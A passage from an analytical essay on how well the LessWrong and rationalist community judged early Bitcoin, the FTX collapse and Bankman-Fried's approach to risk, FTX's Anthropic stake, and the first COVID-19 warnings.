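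In an exchange quoted in Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011), Dai answered that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should buy some with cash. He suggested that most people either hadn't considered a price above $10,000 or thought the probability was closer to 0.01%, which would make a coin worth about $1. Gwern agreed that he should buy, but said he was short of money and not confident enough in his analysis to risk more than some time and electricity. Another commenter replied that Gwern therefore didn't really value a coin at $25.

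In the spring of 2011, the political blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, advised buying a few bitcoins even if the chance of success was one in a million. LessWrong's readers soon quoted the advice, which appeared in *On monetary restandardization*, an essay on how a market might abandon one kind of money for another. If Bitcoin replaced $100 trillion of the world's money, each of the 21 million coins would be worth about $4.8 million. A one-in-a-million chance of that is worth $4.80, more than five times the price of a bitcoin at the time. Yarvin thought success was very unlikely, but likelier than one in a million, and recommended buying no more than ten coins. He doesn't seem to have taken much of his own advice, since he later described himself in *US 60/735,250 and the roots of Bitcoin* as "basically a nocoiner", someone who owns no cryptocurrency.

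Other readers raised sensible doubts. One was that if Bitcoin succeeded, anyone could copy the software and launch a rival, which might divide the value among many currencies. Gwern replied that a copy takes value from the original only if people use it. Dai warned that he hadn't analysed the system's security, that few other cryptographers seemed to have done so, and that flaws in such systems often go unnoticed until cryptographers look for them. Mining could also be a poor deal. One seller offered six months of mining for $3,400, which a commenter expected to produce about 800 coins, then worth roughly $800.

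LessWrong was early to discuss Bitcoin, but so were other sites. Programmers on the Linux news site LWN were arguing about its electricity use in *Bitcoin* (2010), about three months before Clippy's post. On the general discussion site MetaFilter, a commenter in *How would one up one's chances of being in on the next Bitcoin?* (2013) traced the first mention there to May 2011, when a coin cost about $8. The price fell to about $2 that November, so patient MetaFilter readers could have bought for not much more than LessWrong readers who had heard of Bitcoin three months before them.

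*Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool* links to seven earlier articles about Bitcoin on the site and notes that a visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute was running a service for buying coins. A 2013 post, *Bitcoins are not digital greenbacks*, warned readers against trying to time the market. Its writer thought an ordinary person's most realistic way to make a lot of money was to decide that the price was badly wrong, then buy and hold for a very long time.

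In January 2015, after Bitcoin had fallen 80% from its 2013 peak to about $230, a user called Ander urged readers with a high tolerance for risk to consider buying immediately. Ander pointed out that the number of transactions was at a record high, that more shops were accepting bitcoin, and that the price had dropped below the full cost of mining a coin. He told readers to treat the money as lost from the start and never to borrow to buy bitcoin.

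Commenters doubted that a blog reader could know better than the market now that Wall Street was involved. Some of Ander's indicators were published numbers that any trader could look up. Another commenter said Ander had only shown that buying coins was better than buying mining equipment, which was a bad investment anyway. These were good objections, and Ander's indicators were probably worth little. But readers who ignored the objections and spent $1,000 on coins had about $50,000 three years later. Buying was also much easier by 2015 than in 2011, so this tip was arguably more useful to ordinary readers than the 2011 one.

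### What a ten-dollar gamble was worth

Ten bitcoins at 91 cents each cost $9.10. By early 2018 they were worth about $116,000, nearly 12,750 times as much. A buyer in 2011 who expected either that result or a total loss would have broken even, on average, if the chance of success was about 1 in 12,750. Gwern estimated the chance of an outcome about as good at 1 in 2,000, so anyone who found his estimate even roughly believable should have bought.

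The time needed to buy the coins was worth more than the coins, though. One reader who made about $500,000 from cryptocurrency said it took him five hours to learn how it worked, then several days to move money through conversions that he feared might lose it. At $20 an hour, five hours of work adds $100, so the purchase needs odds of about 1 in 1,060 to break even. If the buyer also has a 50% chance of losing the coins or selling them too soon, the break-even odds are 1 in 530. Someone who believed Gwern's figure should then not have bought ten coins. Buying a hundred would have made more sense, since the extra coins take no extra hours of work.

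Alexander compared Bitcoin to cryonics, which most LessWrong readers expect to fail but which might make them immortal, and to the argument for working on AI because the future could be so vast. Such gambles almost always leave people worse off, but he argued that only one has to succeed for the people who take them to end up better off than those who don't.

The argument for taking long shots like Bitcoin holds only if the winners cover the losses on the rest. Suppose a reader accepts every such offer, at $109 each including five hours of work. A thousand offers cost $109,000 and take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If one of them pays $116,000, the reader is $7,000 ahead. If only one in two thousand pays, the offers cost $218,000 and the reader loses about $100,000. Bitcoin's success alone therefore can't settle the argument, which depends on how many similar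 offers people see and how often one pays, and nobody kept a record of those offers.

Other cryptocurrencies were for sale too, and a seller could make much the same argument for each, that it was cheap and would be worth a lot if it succeeded. When Gwern was answering questions about Bitcoin, he was already mining Namecoin, a related currency for registering website names, which never became important. Another reader bought several smaller cryptocurrencies after Alexander's post came out and later reported that they were worth less than he had paid. People have since created millions of tokens, most of them now worthless.

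Moldbug's version is especially weak because it starts from the size of the prize. Only one currency can take over the world's money. If a thousand currencies compete to do it, their average chance of success can't be above 1 in 1,000, and anyone with a copy of the software can add another competitor. With enough competitors, even a one-in-a-million estimate would be far too high. Gwern suspected that educated people refuse to act on such reasoning because it reminds them of lotteries and of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. They have a point, because a bet that is a bargain at 1 in 1,000 can be a bad one at 1 in a million, and someone who can't tell those odds apart can't know which bet they are making.

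Bitcoin stood out because there was evidence about Bitcoin itself. The software worked, strangers were trading the coins, and the design solved a problem that earlier attempts at digital money had not. One commenter remembered being impressed in 2011 by how bad the criticism was. Well-known sceptics asked what would happen if Bitcoin's operator reversed a payment, although the very short paper describing the system makes clear that it has no operator. People needed no great expertise to notice such mistakes, which were a good reason to think the market might be wrong.

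The market was also tiny. The roughly five and a half million coins that existed in February 2011 were worth around $5 million in total. No investment fund would have spent much time studying something so small, which helps explain how amateurs could find a bargain.

### Who made money

In his annual survey in December 2017, Alexander asked readers of Slate Star Codex how much they had made from cryptocurrency. Nine percent of all respondents had made $1,000 or more. Alexander reported that among those who had found the blog through LessWrong, 15% had made that much and 3% had made over $100,000. He gave the community a C and himself an F.

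Both of Alexander's grades depend on what he expected. He imagined God designing an easy test for rationalists by showing the investment of the century only to libertarian programmers who dabbled in strange ideas. By that standard, 3% is dismal. Another reader expected LessWrong's members to do no better than other technology enthusiasts, and thought 15% was a lot.

The survey can't settle this, because it had no comparison group of libertarians or programmers who had never read LessWrong. An essay on whether rationality training works made this complaint and said that Alexander had awarded the C by fiat. Slate Star Codex readers are a poor substitute, since many of them shared the same interests and some had read LessWrong too. People also chose whether to take the survey, and those who had made money may have been more willing to answer a question about it. Nobody checked their figures.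 December 2017 was the height of a boom, so some of the reported profits must have shrunk within weeks unless people sold.

Coming from LessWrong is also only a rough indication that a respondent was there when bitcoin was cheap. One respondent joined in 2014, followed the advice of the 2015 post as far as he could, and made about $1,000 because he had no savings, which he counted as a success. Other members were students in 2011. Excluding everyone who joined after the price had risen would be fairer and would probably raise the percentages.

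Some readers thought Alexander was counting the wrong thing. One estimated, without accounts to support the figure, that the community had collectively made hundreds of millions of dollars because a few wealthy members had bought a lot of coins. He considered this more efficient than thousands of people each spending hours on a small purchase, and expected much of the money to go to charity. Another replied that large gains for dozens of ordinary members would have helped the members more, and that most of the money so far seemed to have stayed in private fortunes.

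MIRI raised about $1.66 million in cryptocurrency during its fundraiser at the end of 2017, on top of a donation of about $1 million earlier that year. Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, gave $763,000 of the fundraiser's total. He took up cryptocurrency before he discovered the rationalists, so his fortune is not evidence of their foresight.

In 2014 a donor gave MIRI about $500,000 in the cryptocurrency Ripple, and MIRI sold the coins. A commenter calculated in early 2018 that they would have been worth $50 million by then. He didn't blame MIRI for selling, and rightly, since a small charity with salaries to pay shouldn't keep half a million dollars in a speculative token.

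The community's later record with cryptocurrency includes the largest disaster in its history, when FTX, an exchange run by effective altruists, collapsed in 2022.

### Why so few readers bought and held

Alexander concluded that LessWrong's members had become much better at forming beliefs than at acting on them, and his own experience was an example. He agreed with the early posts about Bitcoin and looked up how to get some, but gave up after finding a lot of technical instructions. In 2016 he told his father to invest in Ethereum. His father did and multiplied his money by a hundred, but Alexander never got around to buying any.

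Many readers had similar stories. One spent two or three evenings in 2014 trying to buy coins and failed. Another succeeded in December 2010 by repeating to himself "beware trivial inconveniences", a LessWrong warning about how easily small obstacles put people off. Several people suggested that next time a few members with the right skills could easily write instructions, or buy coins in bulk and pass them on.

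But Alexander exaggerated when he described a widespread consensus that buying was a good idea. The discussions contain plenty of doubt. Even Gwern thought that Bitcoin had at best a 0.1% chance of replacing a decent-sized currency. Some readers didn't buy because they accepted the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what people know, and assumed that an amateur couldn't beat the market. One said he still thought that not trying was the right policy, because he would usually have wasted his money, and nobody writes blog posts about the losses they avoided. Yudkowsky said that Bitcoin was fairly low on the list of opportunities he would kick himself for missing.

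People who believed in Bitcoin had reasons not to push it on others. A reader who had bought Ethereum's currency at 80 cents said he was reluctant to persuade his friends to buy because he thought they would most likely lose everything and blame him.

Profiting from bitcoin's long rise required holding it as well as buying it early. Someone who bought at $1 had to hold while the price rose to $30, fell to $2, passed $1,000 and then fell 80%. The argument that bitcoin was a bargain at $1 did not justify holding it at $100. Gwern's estimate, with its multiplication corrected, implied selling once the price passed $2.50.

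An investor who followed ordinary financial advice would have missed nearly all of the gain. One commenter imagined an investor with $100,000 who put 5% into Bitcoin in the spring of 2011 and restored that share every quarter by selling whatever had grown. Ignoring taxes and theft, the investor would have had $414,000 by the end of 2017. If the same $5,000 had bought coins at a dollar each and been left alone, it would have become about $70 million. Leaving alone an investment that makes up almost all of your wealth is terrible advice in general, but the people who got richest from Bitcoin had to do it. A compromise would have been to buy a hundred coins at $1 and sell ten each time the price rose tenfold. This would have raised about $111,000 by the time the price passed $10,000, with sixty coins left over.

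Theft and failed exchanges took much of what remained. One reader bought 200 bitcoins and lost them all in a hack. Another bought ten for about $10 each around 2012 and left them on Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, which went bankrupt in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins. He wrote in 2018 that his coins were worth nothing. He may have been too pessimistic, although a buyer in 2011 had no reason to count on the partial recovery that began in 2024, when the exchange's trustee started returning some of the surviving coins to creditors and each was worth over $50,000.

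A later reviewer of Alexander's post accepted that the hours of work, the risk of theft and the difficulty of holding on to the coins made it much harder to say buying bitcoin had been the obvious choice.

### The right price for the wrong reason

Gwern expected a coin to reach $10,000 if Bitcoin replaced a currency of reasonable size. The price passed $10,000 in late 2017, although Bitcoin hadn't replaced any currency. Alexander noticed this but still gave Gwern partial credit for doing roughly the right thing, which was to consider how large the best case could be and how likely it was, and to see that the price was too low. Alexander also made Gwern's claim sound bolder than it was by writing that Bitcoin had to become the world's currency, which was Moldbug's scenario.

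Gwern deserves only limited credit, because his result is better evidence that Bitcoin was underpriced than that he understood why. He named one route to $10,000 and gave it a very low probability, but Bitcoin got there by another route, to which he gave no probability. This mistake made his estimate too low, so it did no harm to anyone who bought. In other forecasts, someone who considers only one route could just as easily miss a way to lose.

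In 2013 Dai wrote that Bitcoin's monetary policy had failed. Because the supply is fixed, any change in demand changes the price, and people who use the coins for payments have to accept that risk or pay to protect themselves against it. He feared that this would stop Bitcoin from growing very large as a currency, and that Bitcoin might keep a better currency from taking its place. He regretted not answering Nakamoto's email, since he might have talked Nakamoto out of the fixed supply. Other LessWrong users argued that people would hoard a currency whose value they expected to rise.

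A later test came in El Salvador, which made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021. The government charged no capital gains tax on it and gave $30 in Bitcoin to anyone who downloaded and used the official payment app. The app charged no fees for payments, and petrol stations gave a discount to customers who used it. Most users stopped using the app after spending the bonus, and in 2025 the country dropped the rule that businesses must accept Bitcoin.

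Elsewhere, too, people mostly buy Bitcoin to hold it. Americans have been able to invest in it through ordinary stock-market funds since January 2024, and in 2025 the US government announced that it would keep the coins it had seized from criminals as a strategic reserve. Criminals still use Bitcoin for ransoms and illegal sales. People who want to make payments in cryptocurrency often prefer stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth one dollar, to avoid the price swings that worried Dai.

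Bitcoin reached about $126,000 in October 2025, then fell to about $60,000 in February 2026. At that low, the ten coins Moldbug recommended would still have sold for about $600,000, but Bitcoin had come no closer to becoming the global monetary system he described.

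## FTX

FTX's collapse in November 2022 did more damage to the people around the rationalist community than all their failed forecasts about technology. Many of them had wrongly believed that Sam Bankman-Fried was honest and that his fortune would last, which was a different kind of mistake from wrongly predicting an invention. Most of those people were effective altruists, and some of their leaders had heard things about him that the public had not.

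### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT, where the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. He became a Wall Street trader, then in 2017 started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with a group of effective altruists. One of its first profitable trades was buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Japan, where it cost more. He founded FTX in 2019. By 2022 its customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Bankman-Fried*.

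Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can trade. Alameda got other customers' deposits in two ways. Some people who thought they were sending money to FTX were paying it into Alameda's bank account. FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, also testified that he and Bankman-Fried had put "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. These let Alameda keep withdrawing money after its own balance had run out, up to a limit of $65 billion.

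The arrangement could last only while few customers wanted their money back. When cryptocurrency prices fell, Alameda's assets minus its debts dropped from over $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who was running Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet.

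On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of the firm's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created and that would hold its value only while people trusted FTX. A rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its own FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX. Bankman-Fried tweeted that FTX and its assets were "fine", then deleted the tweet. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its new chief executive, John Ray, who had managed Enron's liquidation, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

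Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the trial judge's figures in the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

### The conviction and the repayments

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had testified that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, and that his biggest mistake was having no risk management team. But Nishad Singh, FTX's former head of engineering, said Bankman-Fried had seemed "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the stand, sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

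Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone eventually and had only run short of cash. White reports that at the hearing, Judge Maria Araújo Kahn replied that his misrepresentations "were not to solvency, but liquidity". Bankman-Fried had told customers that their money was safe and that FTX did not invest it. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, relying partly on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that someone who lies to obtain money commits fraud even without intending the victim to lose anything.

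Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, reported that the Justice Department had recorded his pardon request by early June. The journalist Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, notes that he requested the type of pardon that applies after a sentence is completed, which would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early. In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he challenges the use of evidence about victims' losses and the size of the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine". The government has until 16 November to respond.

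FTX's creditors have done much better than expected in 2022. In March 2026, FTX announced a fourth round of payments, worth about $2.2 billion, and later payments to some of its shareholders (FTX 2026). A fifth round of about $900 million followed at the end of July. Payments have reached 105% of approved customer claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), though some claims are still in dispute.

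That percentage is based on prices on the day of the bankruptcy, when a bitcoin cost about $16,900. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX therefore waited years to receive about $17,700, less than a third of what the coin was worth even at its low point in February 2026. Kaplan refused to treat the prospect of repayment as a reason for a lighter sentence. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

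### Who trusted him, and with what

FTX's ties were mostly to effective altruist organisations. Bankman-Fried had worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had presented him as a successful example of earning money in order to donate it. Effective altruists also ran the FTX Future Fund, his main fund for projects meant to improve the long-term future.

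The main rationalist organisation involved was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. It describes itself in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* as the main infrastructure provider for the rationalist and AI safety communities. It took FTX's money but did not run the Future Fund or manage Bankman-Fried's public reputation.

Taking a grant requires little trust, because the recipient gets the money before doing the work. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June and more than $160 million by September. Many recipients knew nothing about FTX's accounts and had no obvious reason to refuse the money.

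The grants were still risky, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts that a company made shortly before it failed. The estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to an extract from the court examiner's findings in *FTX Examiner Report*. *Habryka's Quick takes* reports that the American arm of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return all of the $22.5 million it had received in 2022. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

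Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says it received about $4 million in grants during 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office for researchers. FTX's estate demanded this money and a further $1 million that FTX had paid as a deposit on a property purchase. Habryka says Lightcone never owned the deposit. Lightcone offered to settle for an amount he put at roughly $700,000 to $900,000. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and sued.

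A reader asked Habryka why he hadn't returned the money, since he had often written about the harm FTX had done. He replied that Lightcone was in debt for much of 2023. He had asked its two largest funders for money to give back, but Open Philanthropy refused and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills. He admitted that he had followed lawyers' advice to ignore some of the estate's messages, and said he had come to think this was "kind of a mistake".

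Lightcone and the estate later settled. CinnasVerses, a hostile anonymous commenter, quotes Lightcone as saying that "Jaan and SFC" helped pay for the settlement. Jaan is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and SFC is a funding body associated with him. The estate's deadline for suing most other recipients passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. The exceptions are recipients who had agreed to extend it.

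Planning on Bankman-Fried's future money was a bigger mistake than accepting his grants. In 2021 Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, roughly a third of which was the wealth of FTX's founders. Most of that wealth was in shares in a young cryptocurrency company and tokens that nobody could sell quickly. People nevertheless started organisations and left jobs because they expected plentiful funding. When the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, they warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy invited some of the affected grantees to apply to it for funding.

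This plan would have been unwise even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Alameda lost about three-quarters of its net worth in the months before June 2022, while the public still trusted FTX. Anyone who counted on his billions at their full value was betting heavily on cryptocurrency prices, and could have known this without hearing any private complaints about him.

People who vouched for Bankman-Fried put their own reputations at risk. In March 2022, MacAskill tried to put him in touch with Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for about ten years, so people outside the movement could reasonably assume he had good grounds for the endorsement.

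Some effective altruists and rationalists also kept their own money on FTX, making the same mistake as its other customers. An exchange only has to store deposits and return them when asked, so depositors had no reason to think they were making a bold investment. Nobody knows how many members of either community lost savings this way.

### The warnings

The first serious warning came more than a year before FTX opened, in a dispute inside Alameda that Michael Lewis describes in *Going Infinite* (2023). Early in 2018, Alameda lost track of about $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ripple. Bankman-Fried thought there was an 80% chance it would turn up, so he wanted to count 80% of its value as an asset. Another manager objected that if it never turned up, investors would say Alameda had lied to them.

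The manager was right. An 80% probability may be a good estimate, but investors who see $3.2 million in the accounts will think the firm has that money unless someone tells them it is missing. The rest of the management team and about half the staff left that April. The Ripple later turned up at an exchange in South Korea, which probably made Bankman-Fried more confident in his judgment and less interested in his critics' views about controls.

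In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that several people from early Alameda had warned effective altruist leaders, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried. They had accused him of lying, refusing to adopt normal business controls and having inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Some of the warnings dated from 2018 and 2019. None of the early employees claimed to have foreseen a fraud as large as the one at FTX, which did not yet exist in 2018.

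Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate what its people had known. Mintz found no evidence that anyone there was aware of the fraud. This clears the leaders of complicity, but it doesn't refute the complaint in Alter's report that they had heard about dishonest and reckless behaviour by Bankman-Fried and continued to promote him.

At least one lender seems to have reacted sooner. Semafor reported that Tallinn had lent Alameda more than $100 million in cryptocurrency and asked for repayment in 2018. Recalling the loan could protect him, but it did not warn the people who dealt with Bankman-Fried later.

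In May 2022 Ben Kuhn argued on the effective altruism movement's forum that the biggest risk of spending so freely was grift, by which he mainly meant dishonest people applying for grants. He was right to worry about dishonesty, but he focused on grant applicants rather than on Bankman-Fried. That summer *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, an essay written for a criticism contest under the pseudonym Sven Rone, argued that relying on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried made it hard for the movement to judge how they had made their money.

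Neither writer said FTX had taken its customers' deposits. Rone's warning was still useful, because the movement could have acted on it without knowing whether Bankman-Fried was a criminal. The Future Fund could have asked for several years of grant money in advance, in dollars, and grantees could have avoided commitments that depended on the next payment.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that FTX would default on its customers during 2022 at about 1.3%, as MacAskill later noted. One miss can't show that they were badly calibrated, but the number looks low. In 2013 Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin examined 40 Bitcoin exchanges and found that 18 had closed. FTX was much larger and better funded than most of those, and busier exchanges were less likely to close, so its risk was probably lower than theirs. But a forecaster who started from that base rate would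 have needed very good evidence about FTX's accounts to justify a one-year estimate of 1.3%, and outsiders didn't have it.

### Whether anyone could have known

Defenders of the community point out that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful venture capital firms, put $213.5 million into FTX's companies. Temasek, owned by the government of Singapore, invested $275 million after investigating FTX for about eight months. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested $95 million. All three wrote their investments down to zero. Less than two months before the bankruptcy, Sequoia had published a long, admiring profile of Bankman-Fried, which it later removed from its website.

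Most people who took grants or opened accounts have a good defence, because investors with lawyers, accountants and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could not find the missing deposits either. A researcher applying for a $50,000 grant was not going to find them.

The defence works less well for leaders who had heard the complaints from Alameda. They knew that former colleagues considered Bankman-Fried a liar, even if they didn't know where the deposits were. As an illustration, suppose an outsider gave a 2% chance of serious fraud at a fast-growing exchange, and that such complaints are five times as common about founders who commit fraud as about those who don't. Someone who had heard the complaints should then have put the chance at about 9%. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason not to vouch for someone and an even stronger reason not to build a movement's finances around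 him.

Ambitious start-ups often have bitter disputes, and people who lose them say harsh things, so the complaints needed some checking. The movement's leaders could have asked for FTX's accounts, asked who sat on its board, or asked several of the people who left to explain separately what they had seen. Bankman-Fried would probably have lied to them, as he lied to investors, but learning that FTX barely had a board would have been worrying in itself.

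The investors had also spread their risk. Sequoia told its partners that the fund holding most of its FTX investment had put less than 3% of its capital into the company. The investors and the effective altruists both misjudged Bankman-Fried, but the effective altruists made the larger mistake because they let far more depend on him. The parts of the movement concerned with AI and pandemics lost one of their two largest sources of money in a week, along with much of the public goodwill they had built up.

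Rationalists who were not close to Bankman-Fried are less to blame. Their community had claimed to be unusually good at evaluating evidence, so it is disappointing that it judged FTX no better than Sequoia did. But it would be unfair to treat every LessWrong reader as if they had attended the meetings where people discussed Alameda.

### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had also said publicly that he was willing to take enormous risks. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the second Earth really was as valuable as the first. When Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, Bankman-Fried defended that too.

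Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a player who cares only about expected value should always accept another round. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the original stake. But the player loses everything unless they win all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The expected value exceeds the original stake only because the rare winner ends up with 1,024 times the stake.

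After a hundred rounds, the expected value is about seven times the stake, but the chance of having anything left is less than one in a billion billion billion. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

Most professional gamblers would use something closer to the Kelly criterion, a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956 for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the fraction of wealth to bet is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, or 2%. Someone with $1,000 would bet $20, then 2% of whatever they had after each round. After ten rounds they would have about $1,004 on average, and about $817 if they lost every time. Someone who bet everything each time would have about $1,219 on average but would almost certainly have nothing.

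Bankman-Fried thought Kelly betting was too cautious for him. In tweets in December 2020, he imagined someone with $100,000 who is offered a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times their stake. The Kelly rule recommends betting about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000. He explained that Kelly betting suits people for whom each extra dollar matters less as they get richer. He planned to give his money away, and thought his second billion could do about as much good as his first.

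This is a reasonable argument for a small donor to a large cause. If someone gives $1,000 to a charity that spends $100 million a year on malaria nets, the last dollar buys about as much protection as the first. The argument is much weaker for Bankman-Fried, who was one of the largest donors in fields such as AI safety, where few organisations could spend money well. After the first $100 million a year had funded the best projects, the next billion would have gone to worse ones. By his own reasoning, he should have been much more cautious. The calculation also left out the harm his losses would do to other people.

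The rationalist community had encouraged this way of thinking. In 2008 Yudkowsky urged his readers to "shut up and multiply". For example, they should prefer a 90% chance of saving 500 lives to the certainty of saving 400, because the gamble saves 450 on average. But in the same year he warned that people are bad at judging when a good end justifies a harmful act, because they easily persuade themselves that seizing power or breaking rules will benefit everyone. LessWrong's members also discussed Kelly betting at length. A careful reader of the site would have found arguments against Bankman-Fried's behaviour as well as arguments that he could use to defend it.

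Many people think fraud explains the whole case and decision theory is a distraction. Bernie Madoff ran a larger fraud without any theory of expected value. If Bankman-Fried had played double or nothing with his own money, he would have lost it and nobody would have gone to prison. A trader who secretly took customers' deposits and bet them cautiously, by the Kelly rule, would still have committed fraud. As FTX was failing, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable.

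This view is right about what Bankman-Fried did wrong but explains less well why he did it. Ellison testified that he rejected rules against lying and stealing because he thought only the overall consequences mattered, and that he would accept a coin flip that could destroy the world if the other outcome made it more than twice as good. She said that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". She had a reason to blame him, since she was cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence. But her account of his attitude to risk closely matches what he had told Cowen before anyone accused him of a crime.

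Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk also fits his decision in June 2022. When Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, he could have let the firm fail and accepted a humiliating loss. Using customers' deposits instead gave him a chance of keeping everything, but it risked their money as well as his own. Plenty of desperate businessmen without his philosophical views have made the same choice. His ideas probably made it easier for him, but they cannot have been enough on their own, since thousands of people believe in maximising expected value and have never stolen anything.

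### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's investment in the AI company Anthropic turned out very well. In April 2022 he led a funding round for the company, several of whose founders had ties to effective altruism, and paid about $500 million for his shares. Anthropic was little more than a year old, and ChatGPT had not yet come out. The investment made sense mainly to someone who already believed, as the rationalist community did, that AI would soon be very important.

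By early 2024 FTX held 7.84% of the company. The bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of this stake that March for $884 million and most of the rest within a few months for about $450 million. The sales raised roughly $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid, and White notes that the money substantially helped to repay FTX's customers.

The shares would now be worth far more. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, which would make a 7.84% stake worth almost $30 billion. But Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, so each old share represents a smaller percentage of the company. If this dilution had cut the stake by a third, to about 5.2%, it would have been worth about $20 billion, nearly twice the combined losses of FTX's customers, investors and lenders. Each further $100 billion on Anthropic's valuation would add about $5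 billion to the stake's value.

The estate was still right to sell. Its job was to repay creditors, many of whom needed their money, and keeping the shares would have staked their repayment on one young company. The appeals court ruled that later gains on Bankman-Fried's investments were "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". As a forecast about AI, buying the shares was one of the best calls that anyone close to the community has made. But FTX's customers had never agreed to invest in Anthropic, and they would have recovered even less if it had failed.

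## COVID-19, diet, Japanese monetary policy and light therapy

People remember nanotechnology and FTX because they went very badly and Bitcoin because it went very well, so these cases may give a distorted picture of the community. Members have offered other examples of beating the consensus. One LessWrong user, commenting on *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, wrote that the community's predictions about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID-19 proved it was still worth listening to. Yudkowsky has used diet, Japanese monetary policy and a home-made treatment for winter depression to argue that established experts can miss things an amateur can see.

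Only COVID-19 is a clear success among these examples, and it is a modest one. Members chose the examples as successes, so the examples should look better than a fair sample would.

### The warnings of February 2020

Matthew Barnett posted *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 3,000 confirmed cases. On 6 February Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist whom Alexander had met through LessWrong, wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that it still could be one. She told officials to stop reassuring people, and soon afterwards she urged her readers to buy food and supplies.

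The best-known warning came three weeks later, in Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020). It compared the public to people in a 1960s experiment, who soon left a room filling with smoke if they were alone but mostly stayed if two others seemed unconcerned. Falkovich thought his readers were waiting for permission to prepare, so he gave it to them. He noted that cases outside China were doubling about every five days, a rate that would multiply them by 64 in a month. He had sold 10% of his stocks and bought a month's supplies, and he called the virus the best exam for rationalists since Bitcoin.

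A user called Yarrow argues in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* that the community's pride in this record is based on a myth. In a poll in late January, 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. On 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February, San Francisco declared an emergency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Americans to prepare for the possibility that "this could be bad". The next day, Canada's health minister advised people to stockpile food and medicine. Falkovich published his essay on 27 February, and it appeared on LessWrong a day later.

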